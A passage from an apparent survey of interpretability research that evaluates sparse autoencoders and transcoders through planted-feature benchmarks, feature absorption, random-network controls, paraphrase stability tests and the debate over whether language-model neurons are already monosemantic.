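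When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations add up to nearly the same vector, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well using the wrong directions.

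The second test varied how often features occurred, from about once in 16 vectors to once in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a rare feature hardly affects the reconstruction error, so reconstruction can be good even when most features are missed.

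Even if the inference is limited to TopK SAEs, it depends on choosing the right K. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes another planted-feature experiment, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 and 23.4% with K = 50. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so nobody can check whether K is right for one.

*Group Bias Adaptation*, a training method that assigns groups of latents to different activation frequencies, has a similar weakness. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the method recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features in 128 dimensions. But in the experiment the survey describes, recovery fell from 100% to 3.9% when the assigned frequencies did not suit the data.

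Real features are unlikely to be independent, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made some correlated and others hierarchical. It also scored whether latents were active when their features were present, using F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88 out of 1. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was available in linear form.

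Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite relatively poor reconstruction. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but had poor latents. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its latents got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

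Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Like Gupta and colleagues' argument for InterpBench, this depends on the artificial case being easier in every respect. The SAEs in this benchmark had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately because they consider SAEs for language models too small as well. This is plausible, but the degree of mismatch is a guess.

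The recovery figures also do not measure a common failure rate, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, they come from different data, different kinds of SAE and different rules for what counts as a match.

### When one feature absorbs another

The hierarchical features in SynthSAEBench reproduce a known problem, *feature absorption*. Suppose a network represents "dog" by a unit vector d and "golden retriever" by a perpendicular unit vector g. Every golden retriever is a dog, so the activation for a golden retriever is d + g, while the activation for any other dog is d.

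The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. But another dictionary also reconstructs every activation perfectly:

| | Obvious dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First latent adds | d | d |
| Second latent adds | g | d + g |
| Active on a retriever | both | second only |
| Active on another dog | first only | first only |

An SAE can easily learn the absorbing version. Its first latent can compute (d − g)·x, where x is the activation. This is 1 for an ordinary dog and 1 − 1 = 0 for a retriever. Its second latent can compute g·x.

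In this version, the latent for "golden retriever" has absorbed part of the feature "dog". The sparsity penalty is lower because a retriever activates one latent instead of two. A penalty on the sum of the strengths is also lower, because with directions of length 1, the sum falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

If a fifth of the dogs in the data are retrievers, the "dog" latent activates only on dogs but misses 20% of them, for an F1 of 0.89. Someone looking only at that latent might conclude that the network does not represent a retriever as a dog, although d is present in every retriever's activation. The second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with g, so it would fail a threshold of 0.8.

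"Golden retriever" and "other dog" are arguably just as valid a pair of features, since this dictionary and the planted one both reproduce the vectors exactly. The planted features are correct only because the generator used them. In a network, later computation could show which pair is used, for example if a later layer reads d for every dog. Artificial data have no later layers, so they test whether an SAE recovers the generator's features, not whether it finds the features a network uses.

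### A language model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) fills part of this gap with a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but passes on the output of only the eight most active. The layer's output is therefore the sum of eight known vectors, which the model uses in its own computation.

The neurons are also fairly readable. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 of them and used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

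The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active. For each neuron, they found the learned vector most similar to the one the neuron adds to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, compared with about 0.24 expected for random vectors. This supports using transcoders for MLP layers, but the test particularly favors them because the transcoder has almost exactly the same structure as the layer and could in principle have copied it.

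Even so, it did not recover the neurons exactly. A reconstruction error of only about 1%, the right sparsity and the right number of latents were not enough to guarantee the right vectors. This is a more demanding test of the inference from low error to correct vectors than the artificial data, where the SAEs left about 30% of the variance unexplained.

### Random directions and random networks

For ordinary language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests these scores by deliberately spoiling the SAEs. Some had random output directions that training could not change, and others had random input weights. In a third group, the output directions could turn by at most 37 degrees from a random start. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the spoiled SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

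| Score | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Trained SAEs may still learn something. If only the output directions are random, training can determine when each latent is active, which is what the interpretability score depends on. But a high score on these measures is not evidence that the model uses a latent's direction.

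One can also randomize the network under study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper deliberately omitted the usual correction for multiple comparisons when looking for these correlations, but it also cites research in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialized transformers.

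A latent that responds to "dog" may correctly describe a random transformer's activations, because the transformer still receives different vectors for different words. But it would be a mistake to treat the latent as something the network learned in training.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network and checking whether the trained network's result stands out from theirs. Twenty randomized versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. Randomizing only one block, or using a partly trained model, answers narrower questions. This control might well have exposed Olah's memorizing unit, because repeated data and a sparsity penalty would probably produce a similar unit for a random layer.

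According to the paper, beating a random network is an easy test, and several incompatible explanations may all pass it. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found thousands of incompatible explanations for one XOR network. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit rather than picking one.

### Paraphrases that change the features

A replacement that uses a different mechanism from the model's may work well on ordinary text but fail on unusual inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested SAEs and transcoders for five language models by rewording sentences in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compared the 20 most active latents before and after each rewording, dividing the number of latents in both sets by the number in at least one.

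For GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym reduced this overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, or about 8 or 9 shared latents out of 20. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05, or about 2 out of 20. GPT-2's transcoders did better, at 0.70 and 0.38. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the transcoders did worse than the SAEs, so neither type is consistently more stable.

Some change is expected, because a latent for a word should stop activating when that word disappears. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly. A transcoder is *δ-equivalent* to a layer on a set of inputs if their outputs never differ by more than δ in any coordinate. An SAE's output is instead compared with the activation it reconstructs. Searching for inputs that produce large differences gives a lower bound on the smallest valid δ, and a verifier, as in the circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues,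 gives an upper bound.

In GPT-2, both bounds were larger in later layers, so the problem there isn't just an imprecise verifier. However, the bounds cover a continuous region around the activations of the reworded sentences, including states that no sentence would produce.

Further training to shrink the verified bound reduced it by about 90% for the layer 6 SAE. The average number of active latents fell by 81%, to 13.9. But the verifier could still guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the original top 20 latents.

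GPT-2 itself may cause much of this instability, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. It changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions, and a faithful replacement for the model should change when the model does. On a model such as the Sparse Transformer, one could compare changes in the latents with changes in the eight active neurons to tell whether the instability comes from the model or from the latents.

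### Is planted superposition realistic?

All the artificial data above contain many more features than dimensions, as did Tracr's compressed models on a much smaller scale. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for this packing. In the best-known example, from the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and later layers seemed able to recover it. Cammarata, who found the example with Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

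Cammarata also retrained the network with changes intended to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but afterwards 99% to 100% were. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

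Two studies from the following month support parts of this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in a Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

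One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A researcher who looked only at the inputs, which seem unrelated, would wrongly conclude that the neuron has two functions.

A prediction can involve many neurons even when each neuron has few jobs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

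There is also evidence that compression can mix features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a layer of their Sparse Transformer, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This looks like the opposite of Cammarata's finding that smaller networks learn broader concepts. The difference may be because the dense layer had to reproduce the sparse layer's outputs, while a small network trained from scratch can learn simpler features.

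Even if most neurons serve one function, the residual stream can still be in superposition. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another. The crowding is even greater in the Sparse Transformer, which has readable neurons but 8,192 of them per layer and a stream of only 256 dimensions. Cammarata's findings therefore weaken the case for replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder more than the case for testing SAEs on planted superposition, because researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream.
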